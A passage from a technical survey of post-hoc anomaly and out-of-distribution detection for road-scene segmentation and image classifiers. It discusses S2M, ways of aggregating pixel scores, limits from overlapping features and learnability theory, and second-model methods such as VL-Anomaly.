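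On the SMIYC anomaly track, MSP found only 58 of 262 objects at τ = 0.25 and produced 681 false components, about seven per image. Even these results rely on information that a deployed system would not have. By default, the benchmark uses the labels to choose the threshold with the best pixel-level F1. It then removes components smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 on the obstacle track, limits based on the smallest labelled objects.

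Removing small components reduces false alarms without changing δ, but the minimum size is itself a threshold, and it can delete a distant obstacle. The SAM 2 pipeline of Varghese and colleagues has another such setting, the width of a strip along the road edge. A wider strip suppresses more false alarms there but can hide small obstacles.

### Turning scores into outlines with S2M

S2M, the method of Zhao and colleagues, replaces the pixel threshold with two further networks. It works in three steps:

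1. An existing detector produces a score map.
2. An object detector, Faster R-CNN, reads the map and draws boxes around likely unknown objects.
3. SAM outlines the object in each box, using the original image.

The final mask combines all the outlines. SAM follows the object's visible shape, so a few gaps in the score map won't necessarily split the object.

The table compares S2M with RPL, which supplied S2M's score maps, by the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true masks. Zhao and colleagues used the labels to choose RPL's best threshold for each dataset. They chose no threshold for S2M, which used all its boxes.

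| Public images | RPL with best threshold | S2M |
|---|---|---|
| SMIYC anomaly | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| SMIYC obstacle | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| RoadAnomaly | 51.0% | 58.5% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 36.5% | 70.0% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 15.8% | 30.5% |

The improvement is large, particularly for small obstacles, and S2M adds only 0.06 seconds to RPL's 0.22 seconds per image. The paper also reports much higher component F1 scores, but it averages them over a wide range of thresholds, including many that no user would choose for RPL, so the IoU comparison is more informative.

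S2M removes the pixel threshold for the user, but alarms then depend on its box detector. Zhao and colleagues trained the detector on Cityscapes images with pasted COCO objects, so it learned when to raise an alarm from artificial outliers. Each box also has a confidence value, and detectors such as Faster R-CNN normally discard boxes below some limit. If a tiny or translucent object barely changes the score map, the detector may draw no box around it, and SAM then receives no prompt to segment it.

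S2M can be added after the segmenter is trained, but it isn't a post-hoc score because its box detector also has to be trained. Zhao and colleagues tested it on score maps from RPL and PEBAL, which both train with outliers. It might work less well on the noisier maps from an ordinary segmenter.

### One decision per image

Some systems only need to flag images that require caution or human review. They must combine millions of pixel scores into one number, usually by averaging them. If an unknown object fills 0.5% of an image and scores 0.9 while the rest scores 0.1, it raises the average only from 0.100 to 0.104. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining pixel scores in ten test scenarios and found that the average came close to random guessing in six of them.

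Averaging only the scores above a fixed limit can make an image seem less suspicious when a pixel's score rises. With a limit of 0.5, two pixels with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a result of 0.9, but if the second score rises to 0.6, the result falls to 0.75. Taking the highest average over any small patch avoids this problem and preserves local peaks, but the user has to choose the patch size.

No single method was best in every case, so Guarino and colleagues combine several. They describe each image by a list of summary values, including how strongly the uncertainty clusters and how much of it lies along edges. They then fit a mixture of normal distributions to the lists from known images and give a new image a high score if its list is improbable under that mixture. This combination was among the best methods overall, but it performed poorly on tissue images from a different medical centre.

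Fitting the method requires no unknown examples, but its score still needs a threshold. That threshold now applies to whole images, which suits conformal calibration as long as the user fits and calibrates on separate sets of known images. The guarantee would again cover only false alarms under familiar conditions.

An image-level alarm also does not show where the object is or why the image is unusual. In the street test, Guarino and colleagues used a segmenter trained on video game scenes and counted real Cityscapes images as OOD, so flagging an ordinary real street counted as a correct detection.

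## What no score can recover from a fixed classifier

A better formula, threshold or calibration method can make fuller use of a segmenter's features but cannot add information they lack. Li and colleagues extend this point to a general argument against detecting new classes with a classifier trained only on known ones. They argue that such a classifier can show whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but that neither establishes whether the input belongs to an unknown class.

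### The argument from equal features

The argument has three premises:

1. A score depends on the image only through the network's features. (Logits are a function of the features, so this includes output scores.)
2. Training rewards only features that help to separate the known classes.
3. Some unknown objects differ from known ones only in features that training did not reward.

A network trained to tell cars from trucks need not represent what distinguishes a dog from a truck, so a dog may end up with the same feature vector *z* as a truck. Any formula g(z) then gives the dog and the truck the same score. This applies to distances, energy, recalibrated probabilities and every combination of them, because each is a function of *z*.

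The first premise fails when a score uses something besides the features. A few post-hoc methods do this to a small extent. ODIN computes a gradient with respect to the image, and this gradient can differ between two images with the same features. SupLID groups pixels by colour. The premise fails completely when the score uses a second network that processes the image separately.

The second premise describes the loss correctly, but features that don't reduce the loss can still remain after training. An encoder pretrained on other photographs starts with many such features, and training need not remove them all. The premise also fails when training has an additional goal, such as high uncertainty on outliers.

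The third premise fails for any unknown object that looks unusual even in the rewarded features. The more varied the known classes are, the more features a network needs to separate them, and the fewer unknown objects should go undetected. The argument therefore establishes that blind spots are possible, but experiments are needed to measure how common they are.

Known and unknown inputs rarely produce exactly the same feature vector, so in practice the limit on any score depends on how much their feature distributions overlap. Let p_in(z) and p_out(z) be the densities of the feature vector z among known and unknown inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the ratio p_out(z) / p_in(z). If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and every score has an AUROC of 50%. If they overlap partly, even the ratio cannot separate known from unknown inputs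 perfectly. A post-hoc score is further limited because p_in can be estimated from the training data but p_out cannot.

### Why known data cannot show which features matter

Extending a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how large this handicap can be. In their example, a single feature is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for known inputs and 2 for unknown ones. The table gives the AUROC of two scores in this case and in two variations.

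| Score | Unknown mean is 2 | Unknown mean is −2 | Unknown mean is 2, plus 303 uninformative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature itself | 92.1% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Distance from the known mean | 85.5% | 85.5% | about 55% |

Someone who knows where the unknown inputs lie would use the feature itself, but known data alone can't show whether to flag high or low values. That leaves the distance, which works in both cases but less well. With 304 features, as in the DeepLabv3+ network, random variation in the other 303 almost hides the useful one. The distance then does little better than guessing, although the features still contain all the information.

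*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a general version of this for the Mahalanobis distance. If known and unknown features have the same covariance, the AUROC depends on the distance between their means but not on the direction. The paper also measures the loss in 19 settings with image, text and document classifiers. A linear classifier trained on labelled known and unknown examples separated them with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, using 77 numbers that describe each network's internal response to disturbances. Detectors fitted only to known data came close on easy tasks and trailed by 2 to 10 percentage points on most harder ones. The largest gap was 29 points, on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the best such detector reached 60%.

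### The oracle experiment of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues separated these two sources of error in classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell the features of known images from those of OOD images, and tested it on held-out images. Ordinary detectors have no such labels, so Li and colleagues treat the oracle's AUROC as an upper bound for any feature-based score. They attribute the shortfall from 100% to **indistinguishable features** and call it irreducible.

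They attribute much of the remaining error to irrelevant features. To measure their effect, they ran PCA on known and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This improved on the ordinary distance by more than ten percentage points on average and, for vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

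This selection requires OOD images, and it doesn't transfer between datasets. With one transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from outside the 1,000 known classes, made the distance worse at detecting textures and nature photographs. Describing the known data more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, the fit to known features got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

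The irreducible error fell only slowly as networks got larger. The largest network tested was a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Its features still left an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

The true limit may be higher than the oracle suggests, because a linear classifier can miss a separation that a non-linear one would find. But the oracle also has an unrealistic advantage, because it is trained on the same OOD dataset that it is later tested on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured that advantage by fitting a linear discriminant to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They tested it on held-out images from an OOD dataset used for fitting, and separately on a dataset left out of the fitting. The table gives the average AUROC.

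| Known data | Same OOD dataset | New OOD dataset | Simple score with no fitting to OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

The simple score compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. On CIFAR-100, it beat the fitted discriminant on new datasets, which means that much of what the discriminant had learned was how to recognise particular datasets. Linearity seems to matter less, since a non-linear network fitted to the same features on ImageNet raised the first figure only to 99.1%. The oracle is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a detector could achieve if its designers knew which unknown objects to expect, but it is too high for a detector that has to find any unknown object.

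Li and colleagues tested the dog example by training a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. On images of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In a plot of the two main components, the dogs' features lie almost entirely on top of the cats'. This is good evidence of overlap but not proof that no score could work, because the features may differ along components that the plot leaves out.

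If the features of known and unknown objects overlap, their output scores overlap too. Output scores can also mislead because an uncertain label need not mean an unknown object. ImageNet photographs that show objects from several known classes tend to get uncertain predictions, and output scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks can also be confident on unknown images, and were as confident on images of striped textures as on known images.

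Combining features and logits did not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis distance to MSP. This improved texture detection for some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or the nature photographs. ViM, a published combination method, was also inconsistent. The gains of SupLID and Energy-Aware NECO are consistent with this. A combination can recover information that each part lacks, but it cannot separate inputs with equal features.

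### What carries over to pixels

All these experiments use classifiers that make one decision per image or document. The first premise also holds for segmentation, because a score computed from a pixel's feature vector cannot separate two pixels with the same vector. But a pixel's vector depends on a wide patch of the scene, which changes how often two pixels have similar vectors.

Context can help the features distinguish an unknown object from a known class that it resembles. A dog's flank may look like a pedestrian's coat, but a dog in the middle of a lane has different surroundings from a person on a pavement. Segmentation also requires more of the features than image classification does, because the network has to outline every object. Its features must therefore respond to any object on the road, even if the last layer then assigns the wrong class.

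Context can also hide an object. If one feature vector represents 16 by 16 pixels, an obstacle of 8 by 8 pixels fills at most a quarter of them, and the vector may mostly describe road. Two objects that look very different up close can then become indistinguishable in a street scene.

A score can also use the vectors of neighbouring pixels. It could then distinguish two objects unless they matched across a whole region, including its shape. For example, it could flag a region labelled "person" that had four legs and a tail, even if each pixel looked ordinary. SML and SupLID use neighbouring pixels mainly for smoothing and averaging, so they leave most of this information unused.

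Hölle and colleagues trained a small classifier on a segmenter's frozen features to recognise pasted objects, and this is the closest thing to a pixel-level oracle. It did well on five test sets, which suggests that the segmenter's features contained most of the information needed to find the objects in those tests. If other segmenters are similar, much of the error of ordinary post-hoc scores on these benchmarks comes from not knowing which features matter, and less of it is irreducible.

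A direct test would train an oracle on the pixels of a frozen segmenter. Pixels from the same dog are nearly identical, so the training and test pixels would have to come from different images. Given Lee and Kang's results, they should also come from different datasets.

### Domain feature collapse

A network may also discard information about what kind of image it is given. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers trained on images from a single domain, such as satellite images or tissue samples. It divides an image's content into two independent parts. The class features x_y determine the image's label, and the domain features x_d show what kind of image it is.

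Their theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. Suppose the network's representation z keeps everything it needs to predict the label and is otherwise as compressed as possible. Then

I(x_d; z) = 0

so z contains no domain information. If every training image is an X-ray, representing that fact takes up capacity and never helps to identify the disease.

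The assumptions are idealised. Ordinary training does not compress a representation this far, as the paper acknowledges, and class and domain features are rarely independent in real images. The theorem also describes z only on the training distribution, so it may not cover how the network responds to a foreign image.

For partial compression, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which turns missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose an image is equally likely to come from either of two domains, so that one bit would identify the domain. If z provides 0.1 bits of information about the domain, any detector that uses only z must be wrong at least 32% of the time.

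Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 datasets, holding out a third of the classes in each as unknowns from the same domain. For foreign domains, they used images such as handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. The table gives the average FPR95 over ten of the datasets, excluding a set of rock photographs that they treat as an outlier.

| Network | Score | New classes, same domain | Foreign domains |
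|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, pretrained only | Nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on the known classes | Nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the known classes | Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the known classes | MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the known classes | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence for the theory. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network on a single domain raised false alarms on foreign domains from 0.9% to 25.4%, while detection of new classes improved. The fine-tuned networks still detected foreign domains much better than new classes, so they had kept some domain information, and "collapse" is too strong a word. The score also affects how much of this information a detector can use. When a network trained on colon tissue was used to detect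 chest X-rays, FPR95 was 41.0% with ReAct and 3.3% with MSP.

Cityscapes is also a fairly narrow domain. A cow in a German street is a new class in a familiar domain, which suggests that pretrained features alone would struggle to detect it. But a pixel's features describe a patch rather than the whole image, and a patch of cowhide may differ as much from Cityscapes images as a handwritten digit does from a tissue classifier's training images. These experiments do not show whether detecting the cow is more like detecting a new class in a familiar domain or detecting a new domain.

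### When detection is learnable at all

The limits so far concern particular networks. A more general question in learning theory is whether any procedure that sees only known data can learn to detect unknown data. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider a family of pairs, each consisting of a distribution of known inputs and a distribution of unknown inputs. Detection is learnable if some procedure, given enough known examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error on every pair. It is "uniformly" learnable, a stronger condition, if the same number of examples is enough for every pair.

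Perfect detection is impossible when known and unknown inputs overlap, and the paper's main negative result is that it can be impossible even when they don't.

| What the procedure may assume | Learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum size | Yes | Yes, if the known data also lie within a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a density without abrupt changes for the known or unknown data | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |

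The first row fails because any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and unknown inputs could fall in any of them. If a share α of all inputs is unknown, no procedure can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair. With 10% unknown inputs, that bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from calling everything known. This disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever the regions to be learned are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

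With a gap of at least τ, it is enough to accept only inputs within a distance τ of a known example. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, so the theory gives some support to distance scores. However, the user has to know τ in advance and cannot learn it from known data alone.

The number of examples can also be too large to collect. Covering a solid ball of radius 2τ in 304 dimensions takes at least 2³⁰⁴ (about 3 × 10⁹¹) balls of radius τ. Real features usually lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions, which is why nearest-neighbour detection can work.

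A post-hoc score can fully separate two kinds of input only if their feature vectors don't overlap. Photographs of cats and dogs may never be identical, but a network can still give them overlapping features. A different network could keep those features apart.

### Broader pretraining and outlier exposure

Broader pretraining weakens the second premise by giving the network features that the known classes alone don't require. Li and colleagues tested 54 image classifiers and found that MSP generally detected unknown images better when the classifier was more accurate. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from that same larger collection, so the encoder had already trained on the supposedly unknown classes.

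That makes the benchmark result less impressive, but the approach can still be useful. An encoder pretrained on millions of photographs of deer and sofas may represent them distinctly, even though the segmenter's last layer has no class for them. The benefit is less certain for objects rare in the pretraining data, and the DINOv2 results show that fine-tuning can undo part of it.

Outlier exposure also targets the second premise, by training the network to be uncertain about examples of unknown objects. Its gains for segmentation can be large, but Li and colleagues point to two weaknesses. They compared a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained with outliers as well. Training with outliers improved detection on most datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on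 familiar classes under new conditions, such as blur and fog. Measuring mIoU on clear-weather Cityscapes images would not reveal such a loss.

Adding an explicit "unknown" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. No training set can include something similar to every possible obstacle on a street.

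### A second model that processes the image independently

Adding a second network removes the first premise, because two objects with the same features in the segmenter can have different features in the second network. Yang and colleagues propose a simple two-stage version. The first stage computes nearest-neighbour distances in the features of an unmodified DINOv2 network and flags any image that is further from the training data than 99% of the training images are. The second stage applies an ordinary score, computed from the classifier's own features, to the remaining images.

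With the nearest-neighbour score on ResNet-50, this filter reduced FPR95 on foreign domains from 25.8% to 2.5%, but it made practically no difference on new classes in the same domain (64.3% compared with 64.4%). The filter also falsely flags about 1% of known images regardless of the second stage, and a few unusual training images can make its threshold too loose.

For street scenes, He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, present VL-Anomaly, which adds CLIP to a mask classifier. They keep the segmenter and CLIP frozen while they train an additional module that aligns the segmenter's features with text descriptions of the 19 known classes. The training uses outliers made from COCO images. The final score combines three quantities for each class k:

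s = 1 − maxₖ (0.7 · S_conf + 0.2 · S_text + 0.1 · S_img)

S_conf is the segmenter's confidence, S_text measures how well the aligned features match the class description, and S_img measures how well the whole image matches it according to CLIP. Only S_img is computed from the image independently of the segmenter. It has one value per class for the entire image, so two pixels in the same image with equal S_conf and S_text still get the same score.

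An ablation on the public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found shows how little the independent part contributes.

| Version | AP | FPR95 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmenter without CLIP | 46.0% | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| With aligned features and learned text prompts | 69.7% | 9.2% | 7.9 |
| With S_img as well | 69.5% | 8.4% | 6.7 |

Almost all of the gain in AP comes from reading the segmenter's own features better. The full method also produces nearly twice as many false alarms at 95% recall as the original segmenter. He and colleagues tuned the three weights by hand on several datasets, which makes the result harder to repeat on a new segmenter.

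VL-Anomaly is therefore a weak test of a second model. A stronger test would use the second network to give each pixel its own score, for example the distance between the pixel's DINOv2 features and those of known pixels, and add that to the segmenter's score. The SAM 2 pipeline of Varghese and colleagues scores pixels independently, but only on whether they belong to the road.

Adding a second model is compatible with a frozen segmenter, but not every way round the limit is.

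| Approach | Deployed segmenter unchanged | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broader pretraining | No, it requires a new segmenter | Scores computed on the new segmenter are post-hoc, but the pretraining is not |
| Outlier exposure or an "unknown" class | No | Not post-hoc |
| Filter with a pretrained second network | Yes | Post-hoc addition, with no outlier images |
| VL-Anomaly | Yes, if the system keeps its original class labels | Post-hoc addition, with a trained module and outlier images |

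Neither addition is strictly a post-hoc score, because both need another model. The argument from equal features also applies to the two networks together, since an object remains undetectable if its features match those of known objects in both. A second network therefore helps most when it is trained differently enough from the segmenter that the two mistake different unknown objects for known ones.
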